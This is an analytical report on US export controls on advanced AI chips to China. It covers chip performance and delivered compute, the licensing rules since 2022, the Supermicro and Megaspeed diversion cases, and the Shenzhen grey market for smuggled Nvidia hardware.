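# Smuggled, Counterfeit and Substandard AI Chips and the Efficacy of Export Controls

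## What the controls restrict and how to measure a chip's worth

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Exporting a controlled chip to China requires a BIS licence, which for most of that time the agency has refused by default.

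Controlled chips still reach China. Smugglers route them through third countries, traders resell them, and workshops repair worn ones or rebuild gaming cards for use in servers. Chinese firms also make their own substitutes. How much this supply matters depends on the number of chips and what each one can do. Many smuggled chips are new and genuine, and should run as well in a Chinese data centre as in an American one.

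### What an AI chip does

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Using the model means multiplying an input by those numbers, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at once, while an AI chip does many thousands. The chip's peak speed is higher when the numbers are stored less precisely, in fewer bits. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers.

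Training builds a model from data. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, the software adjusts each parameter to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many times. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A single H100 would have needed roughly 3,000 years, so Meta used up to 16,384 of them. A small group of H100s would also have had too little memory. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes of working data per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes for this model, which would fill the memory of more than 80 H100s.

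All those chips work on one model, so they have to exchange their corrections at every step before any of them can go on. They do this over links called the interconnect. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

Inference, which means running a finished model for users, is less demanding in this respect. At one byte per parameter, the same Llama model takes up 405 gigabytes, so it fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary server with eight H100s. A company with millions of users still needs many servers, but each can answer its own users without exchanging data with the others. A buyer who gets chips in scattered lots of eight or sixteen can therefore use them for inference fairly easily, though assembling them into a training cluster is much harder.

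Inference depends heavily on memory because the chip has to reread the model's parameters to produce each word or fragment of a word. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so with a 70-gigabyte model stored on one chip, it can produce at most about 48 fragments a second for a single user. Nvidia's H20, built to comply with the American limits, has only 15% of the H100's peak computing speed, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and could produce up to about 57 fragments. Operators usually let many users share each reading, which makes peak computing speed matter more. Both chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor. HBM is scarce in China, and the United States controls its export too.

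The table uses Nvidia's published figures for the server versions of six chips.

| Chip (generation) | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 624 | 0.32 | 80 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 1,979 | 1.0 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H20 (Hopper) | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
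| H200 (Hopper) | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500–5,000 | 2.3–2.5 | up to 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500–5,000 | 2.3–2.5 | up to 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The third column is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the usual unit for adding up different chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, uses this unit and defines it by 8-bit speed alone. This definition is convenient but a bit crude, because the H200 counts the same as the H100 despite having far more memory, and the H20 counts for almost nothing although it is a decent inference chip.

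### Delivered compute

Peak speed is a ceiling that no real workload reaches. A fairer measure of what a stock of chips is worth is delivered compute, the calculation that the chips perform in practice:

delivered compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time running × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves while it runs. Breakdowns and repairs reduce the share of time that the job is running. Meta published both figures for Llama 3. Utilisation was between 38% and 43%, and during one 54-day period the job ran more than 90% of the time despite 466 interruptions. With 16,384 chips, a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, 40% utilisation and 90% running time, Meta would have performed about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in those 54 days. Meta is a rich company and had new hardware and the manufacturer's support, but it still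 got little more than a third of the chips' peak speed.

For inferior hardware the useful figure is the ratio to a reference chip over the same period. Take a chip with half the peak speed of the reference. Suppose that slower links and less mature software hold it to two thirds of the reference chip's utilisation, and that more frequent faults hold it to 90% of the running time. Then it delivers

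0.5 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.30

of what the reference chip delivers. None of the three handicaps looks crippling alone, yet the buyer now needs more than three chips to replace one. In training the real number is probably higher, since a bigger cluster has more links to wait for and more parts that can fail.

The ratio also varies with the workload. A chip with slow links to other chips may lose half its utilisation in a large training run but almost none when it serves a small model from a single server. Describing a chip as "60% of an H100" is therefore incomplete without naming the workload.

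### The rules on chip sales since 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued its first rule requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Its main concern was that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up military decisions. It also cited the surveillance of citizens. The rule applied to chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a data transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Covington (2022). The rule covered the A100, which has a processing score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

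Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the same arithmetic speed as the original chips but slower links between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. The slower links reduced utilisation somewhat in large training runs but otherwise made little difference to buyers.

A year later, in October 2023, BIS replaced the interconnect test with two measures: "total processing performance", which is close to the old speed scale, and performance density, which divides that score by the chip's area. It controlled any chip scoring 4,800 or more, regardless of interconnect. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS also added lower bands for chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The agency explained that chips under the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".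 It exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if they score under 4,800, which matters for gaming cards.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fall just under the limits. The H20 scores 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the following spring, equal to about 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e per chip, that is nearly 1.5 million chips at around $12,000 each. Chinese buyers therefore paid about $80,000 per H100e, several times what an H100 cost elsewhere, presumably because they wanted the memory.

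In April 2025 the Trump administration closed this route too by requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, and sales stopped. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. In August it announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, though Fortune (2025) reported late that month that no regulation for this existed yet and that Nvidia had booked no H20 sales to China in its latest quarter.

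By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government, which restricted imports of the H20 and pressed companies to buy Chinese processors. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call, and the large orders it had hoped for never came.

The next chip on offer, the H200, was much better. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of it and of AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a processing score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,800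 and 4,800. The B200 and B300 exceed both limits, so BIS still presumes refusal for them.

The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment on American soil. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. BIS also kept the presumption of refusal for shipments that start outside the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must pass through America, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

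From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000) among the buyers. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. If most of the approved chips were of the H200 class, these six months of licences covered more computing power than the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

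Despite the approvals, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. China admitted the first H200s in August under its own import licences. Each company's US allowance was up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

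About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told firms that they might get fewer than 200,000 in all to use for training, and that they should favour Chinese processors for inference.

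On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them and had no plans to. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. Her sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, while an H200 normally sells for roughly $30,000. Nvidia may not yet have booked the sale of much of that stock, other sellers may own part of it, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

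As of late November 2026, the United States permits H200 sales to China with a licence, but Nvidia is making no such sales and China admits few of the chips. The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

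### Six kinds of supply

Chinese buyers who cannot purchase freely from Nvidia have six kinds of alternatives. Each kind either reduces the compute delivered in a different way or does not reduce it at all.

New diverted servers lose the least of their worth because their chips are the same as any others from the factory. In diversion, someone buys controlled chips lawfully, usually through a company outside China, and sends them on to a buyer barred from having them. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, Nvidia's best at the time. It also estimates that the average smuggled chip that year had about 1.7 times the speed of an H100 and more than eleven times that of the H20, the chip Nvidia had built for lawful sale in China. These model estimates have wide margins and rest partly on allegations that no court has yet tested, but they suggest that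 the illicit supply is not mostly junk.

Used and repaired chips, mostly A100s and H100s, keep their original peak speed but run for less of the time, because worn parts fail more often and the owner cannot send them back to Nvidia. Workshops also convert consumer gaming cards for servers by adding memory and fitting a suitable cooler. These cards have lower utilisation because they lack the fast links of data-centre chips, but one that can hold a whole model by itself can still work well for inference.

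A counterfeit is a chip or card that a dealer sells as a different model. It might be an older chip with a newer label, which still provides some computing power, or it might not work at all. If buyers cannot trust labels, they have to test every unit and will pay less even for genuine ones.

The last two kinds are lawful to sell in China. Manufacturers weaken some chips to comply with the American rules, as Nvidia did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. Trade in such weakened chips is still large. According to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile, in October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, an export-compliant graphics card, at a total list price above $35 billion. Domestic substitutes, above all Huawei's Ascend series, need no American licence to sell, although the controls on manufacturing equipment and memory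 limit the number and quality of the chips Chinese firms can make.

Chips can move from one category to another. A server that a front company diverted in 2023 may be worn and under repair by 2026. Much of this trade passes through the grey market, meaning resale outside the maker's authorised channels. As Epoch AI points out, selling controlled chips inside China is not illegal, so dealers there can advertise fairly openly.

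### Four things a control can achieve

People who argue over whether export controls "work" often have different effects in mind. A control can deny chips to a buyer, delay them, raise their cost or lower their quality.

Denial means that the chips never arrive by any route. Measuring it requires comparing how many chips Chinese firms own with how many they would have bought in an open market, and nobody can observe the second number. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications give some idea of demand, though buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

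Delay can matter even when every chip eventually arrives. Nvidia released the H200 in 2024, and the first lawful deliveries reached mainland China about two years later. This reduces the duration term in the formula, because a chip that arrives two years late does two years less work for the buyer. By then it also competes with Blackwell chips that are more than twice as fast.

The usual measure of cost is the price premium, the ratio of the grey-market price to the price of the same hardware where its sale is legal. Epoch AI uses resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Poor performance multiplies the effect of the premium. The chip in the earlier example delivers 0.30 of the reference chip's compute. If both chips have the same list price and the buyer pays a premium of 1.5, each unit of delivered compute costs five times as much (1.5 / 0.30). A company with enough money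 may be able to pay this without slowing down, but a university laboratory probably can't.

The H800 and the H20 are examples of lower quality. China got large numbers of these chips, but they were worse for training advanced models, the use that most worried BIS. The H20 also shows how controls can restrict the wrong specification, since Chinese firms could still buy chips with excellent memory bandwidth just as inference was becoming a larger part of the work.

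A control can have one of these effects on a shipment without the others. When a smuggler delivers a new B200 server at twice its normal price, the control has doubled the price but has neither kept the chips from the buyer nor lowered their quality. When a buyer gets an RTX Pro 5500 at list price, the control has lowered the quality of the chip without raising its price.

China's own import policy makes all four harder to attribute to American controls. Any Chinese laboratory short of H200s in November 2026 was short partly because its own government had left them in a Hong Kong warehouse. The same applies to H20s after the summer of 2025. From then on, a low count of American chips in China is weak evidence that American controls kept them out.

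## New servers sent through front companies: Supermicro and Megaspeed

New servers are the most valuable of the six kinds of supply and are central to a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, with conspiring to divert its machines to China. On 8 December 2026 they made public a new version of the indictment, which ties the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. One of the men has pleaded guilty, and the others have not yet been tried.

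### The Supermicro indictment

The three men were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment refers to the company only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro confirmed that prosecutors had told it of the indictment, according to The Standard's *US charges 3 people tied to Super Micro Computer*.

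The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them and shipped them to China, and nobody involved had an export licence.

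Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not given a figure for the whole period. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

Customs records for Megaspeed's imports imply a price of about $34,000 per chip overall and $45,000 for the newest kind. At those prices, $510 million buys roughly 11,000 to 15,000 chips, and $2.5 billion buys roughly 56,000 to 74,000. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that the indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as controlled chips. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that the diverted servers held H200s and B200s. The $510 million of servers shipped in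 those few weeks would then come to between 15,000 H100e, if all the chips were H200s, and 28,000 H100e, if all were B200s.

Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China by then, and that the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses to take their place. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

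If each replica stood in for a server with the usual eight chips, even 2,000 replicas would mean 16,000 missing chips, more than the $510 million figure implies. The replicas also show that an inspection proves little if the inspector only counts boxes and reads serial numbers, because someone has to open a server or switch it on to establish that it is real.

### The link to Megaspeed

The December indictment adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he used them as fronts to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors say he also financed the purchases and arranged the shipping. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*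 (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports allegations that Supermicro's compliance department put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but that Liaw kept working with Shao. Liaw allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order would include more than 8,000 chips.

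Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. The next month, Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was starting to accept orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly, to "catch up the early market share". The servers were probably a newly released model, in which case Shao's customers could get them about as early as anyone else.

By the summer of 2025, the server maker and the chip designer had marked Megaspeed as a customer to avoid. If prosecutors are right, its orders continued under other names. Company-1 is probably one of those names rather than Megaspeed itself, because Supermicro's servers were still reaching China through Company-1 two months after the hold on Megaspeed. Refusing to deal with a listed company does little if another company can soon place the same order.

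The US attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr mentions one of them, a conglomerate. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that one of the companies owned by Shao, the middleman, develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors have not publicly described any military use of the servers, and a conglomerate with military ties could also have bought them for ordinary commercial use.

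| Person | Alleged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Supermicro co-founder who arranged the sales | Has pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker who helped prepare the replicas | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Shuwei Shao | Businessman who financed and shipped orders | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

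*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun's plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. The four counts cover conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Sun's admission makes it hard to dispute that a diversion scheme existed, though Liaw can still argue that he had no part in it. Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might be relevant to his defence.

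Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it said that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the men's conduct broke its policies. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Liaw has left the company's board.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a 2025 Bloomberg investigation of the company. Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm. A Singaporean owner bought it in November 2023, and Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days later. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia. Customs records show that this included around 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation.

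None of this was necessarily illegal, because the United States allowed companies outside China to buy these chips and rent them to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. Megaspeed rented capacity to Alibaba. Suspicion grew when people tried to find the chips.

Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Customs records list 136,000 chips, which would put Nvidia's count at about 86,000. Crypto News Navigator, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia's inspectors saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited the data centres, although at least 68,000 had arrived in the region. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they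 had no Megaspeed hardware.

Electricity capacity is another way to check where Megaspeed's chips were. Its largest site by far was at Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, which had set aside 68.4 megawatts for it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). By Nvidia's specifications, an eight-chip server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 kilowatts with B200s. The site could therefore have run between 38,000 and 54,000 chips at full power, while 136,000 chips would need roughly 200 megawatts. Megaspeed had other sites, but probably more than half of its stock was outside this one. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that it had given all 68.4 megawatts to another tenant, which raised the question of where the servers there would go.

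Nvidia says the missing chips were in storage. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. This explanation is plausible, because AI companies often receive chips before they have the power to run them. It is less convincing given that prosecutors in the Supermicro case found a warehouse full of replicas. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers in early December 2026 that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to find out whether any had occurred. According to Fortune, he testified that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes.

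Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company. The GB300 combines B300 chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Nvidia sells much of its output through server makers, and Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion probably happened at the level of the "customer's customer's customer". He may well be right, but that means Nvidia's bans depend on how well its partners enforce them.

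#### Who paid for the hardware

Internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters obtained help to explain how a company with so little cash could buy so much. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That total includes overlapping deals and amendments, so it does not measure sales. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

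Both entries come to about $3.45 million per unit, roughly the price of Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips connected by high-speed links. If the units were NVL72s and the two entries do not overlap, Apex's deposits covered about 76,000 chips, which could account for most of the Blackwell chips that Megaspeed imported. Alibaba may therefore have paid in advance for much of that stock.

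The records may also explain the imports of November 2025. One agreement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), due by the end of February 2026. At the GB300's 16-bit speed of 2.5 petaflops, that is 17,928 chips, or exactly 249 cabinets of 72. The chips that arrived in November cost about $44,860 each, so 17,928 would cost $804 million. Megaspeed's records contain a GB300 order for $804 million, placed with an American supplier that has ownership ties to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The figures match so closely that the agreement, the order and most of the November shipment probably involve the same hardware, which Megaspeed bought to fulfil a rental contract.

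This supports Megaspeed's account of itself as a rental business. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China, or whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through. But a rental contract does not establish where the machines are or explain why Nvidia's inspectors saw so few of them. The servers that Shao allegedly bought for Megaspeed may already be included in the 136,000, so adding the two together could count some chips twice.

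Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. In 2025, Nvidia said Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The United States put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips.

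Reports in late November 2026 placed a complete GB300 NVL72 cabinet at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Its maker, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, said it had shipped the cabinet to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unconfirmed. One cabinet is not evidence about the other 50,000 chips, but it suggests that even Nvidia's largest and most delicate products can be moved from Malaysia to China.

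### What the buyers received

A diverted eight-chip server comes with fast links between its chips built in. Joining many servers into a training cluster takes additional network equipment, but NVL72 cabinets need less of it because each already links 72 chips. One cabinet has roughly 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about three times the 6.5 terabytes of working data for training Llama 3's largest model.

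The possible uses of this hardware depend on how much of it ends up in one place. A single GB300 cabinet running at 40% utilisation would need almost 17 years to repeat the Llama 3 training run. A company with all the servers in the $510 million shipments could have done it in 7 to 12 weeks, assuming the same utilisation and running time as Meta. Prosecutors have not said how many customers shared those shipments. If there were dozens, most of the servers were probably used for inference and smaller training jobs.

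The buyer's penalty is mostly financial. The chain in the Supermicro case included brokers, a front company, a logistics firm and a financier, all of whom were presumably paid. Their margin is partly payment for bearing most of the legal risk. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison, while a buyer in China, where selling controlled chips is legal, has much less to fear from an American court.

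If the buyer pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, as Epoch AI assumes for smuggled chips, and a shortage of spare parts cuts running time to 95% of what a supported customer would get, each unit of delivered compute costs 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal amount. The multiple was five in the earlier example of an inferior chip at a premium of 1.5. A large Chinese internet company would dislike paying double for the best hardware but could afford it, and chips are only one of its costs.

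The cost of losing Nvidia's support is harder to estimate. The owner of a smuggled server cannot return a failed chip to Nvidia, and Meta's 466 interruptions in 54 days suggest that even new machines fail regularly. By contrast, the Commerce Department has let Nvidia send parts to Megaspeed since the 2025 ban, so a server that stayed in Southeast Asia could still get official repairs.

This channel also caused little delay. B200 servers had been on the market for only a few months in the spring of 2025, when the $510 million shipments allegedly went to China. Lawful buyers in mainland China waited about two years for the H200, a slower chip. Buyers who used smugglers therefore got better hardware sooner than companies that waited for a licence.

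The supply is unreliable, though. A compliance hold, an arrest or a raid can cut it off halfway through an order, and a company that needs 10,000 identical chips for one training run cannot do much if only 6,000 arrive. This risk probably deters planners of large clusters more than the price does, although, judging by the sums in the indictment, at least some customers seem to have accepted it.

### Smaller cases and known users

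Most American prosecutions have involved far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida who had allegedly exported 400 A100s to China in two shipments. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which would have contained ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The 400 A100s that got through have a combined peak speed equal to about 130 H100s, which is less than that of the single cabinet that turned up in Shanghai.

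In March 2026, prosecutors brought another modest case, against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The three allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Even $10 million would buy only about 300 chips at Megaspeed's average price.

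Constantin reports that prosecutors brought a larger case in the autumn, charging a Californian man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, containing perhaps 7,000 to 9,000 chips. Two cases of this size account for more smuggling than dozens like the one in Florida, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the volume of smuggling. Effective enforcement depends on finding the few people who can place orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars with a server maker.

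It is harder to find out who uses the chips. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The sellers were companies without the usual credentials, and the chips were buried in contracts worth millions of dollars. The average price was about $30,000, close to what an H200 normally costs, though prices in bundled contracts may be unreliable.

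Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. An institute that owned them all could fine-tune existing models and run large ones, but it would need decades to train a model the size of Llama 3. Yet C4ADS reports that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The first American rule, in 2022, was mainly meant to hinder weapons design and military planning, and some of that work fits on a few servers. A weapons laboratory that needs only sixteen chips would therefore not be stopped by controls that hold back a big AI company by limiting it to tens of thousands.

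C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, or about the price of one eight-chip H100 server. The group thinks its figures almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records. The Supermicro case supports this view, since the servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth $510 million, 38 times as much as all 50 shipments.

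Some of the newest chips have gone to organisations much larger than a university laboratory. B300s have appeared in the network of China Telecom, one of China's three big state-owned carriers. They probably came without a licence, since BIS still applies a presumption of denial to that chip. China Telecom has the data centres, electricity and engineers to use them fully, which a small buyer of smuggled servers may lack.

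## The Shenzhen resale market: prices, fakes and unverified goods

A buyer who cannot order hundreds of servers through a front company can still try Shenzhen, the southern city at the centre of China's electronics trade. Reporters who have visited agree that controlled chips are on sale there and that many are genuine. The prices they report should be treated with more caution, because most are asking prices rather than sale prices. In late November 2026, sellers were asking $3 million or more for an eight-chip B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the United States.

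### What reporters found

The best evidence of completed sales comes from a July 2025 Financial Times investigation. According to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*, the newspaper drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) adds that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May to firms that equip data centres for Chinese AI groups.

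A company in Anhui province was one of the biggest sellers. It and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million worth of ready-built B200 racks from mid-May, at $489,000 each, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. If each rack was an ordinary eight-chip server, the reported $1 billion would have bought about 2,000 racks at that price, or 16,000 chips (around 40,000 H100e).

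The racks came from Supermicro, though the Financial Times found no evidence that the company took part in smuggling. Some were probably among the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment. Those servers allegedly reached China just before the Anhui company's sales rose sharply, so adding the two sums would probably count some servers twice.

In August 2025 Gamers Nexus, an American computer hardware reviewer, published a long video investigation, later released in written form as *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Its team spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Taipei and other cities, interviewing middlemen, users, traders and repairers. When asked about the ban, several people answered with a Chinese idiom that means "open one eye, close one eye". Each contact introduced the team to at least one more, until it could follow a chip from smuggler to user. This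 is a good way to learn how a trade works, but it doesn't show how big the trade is, because contacts can introduce each other whether it is small or huge.

When The Washington Post visited Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's enormous electronics market, in November 2026, sellers were offering Nvidia's best chips alongside smartwatches and drones. The market is a few miles from the villa where Presidents Trump and Xi had met the week before (Political Wire, *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China*, 2026). One stallholder said that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years (Shalev, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, 2026).

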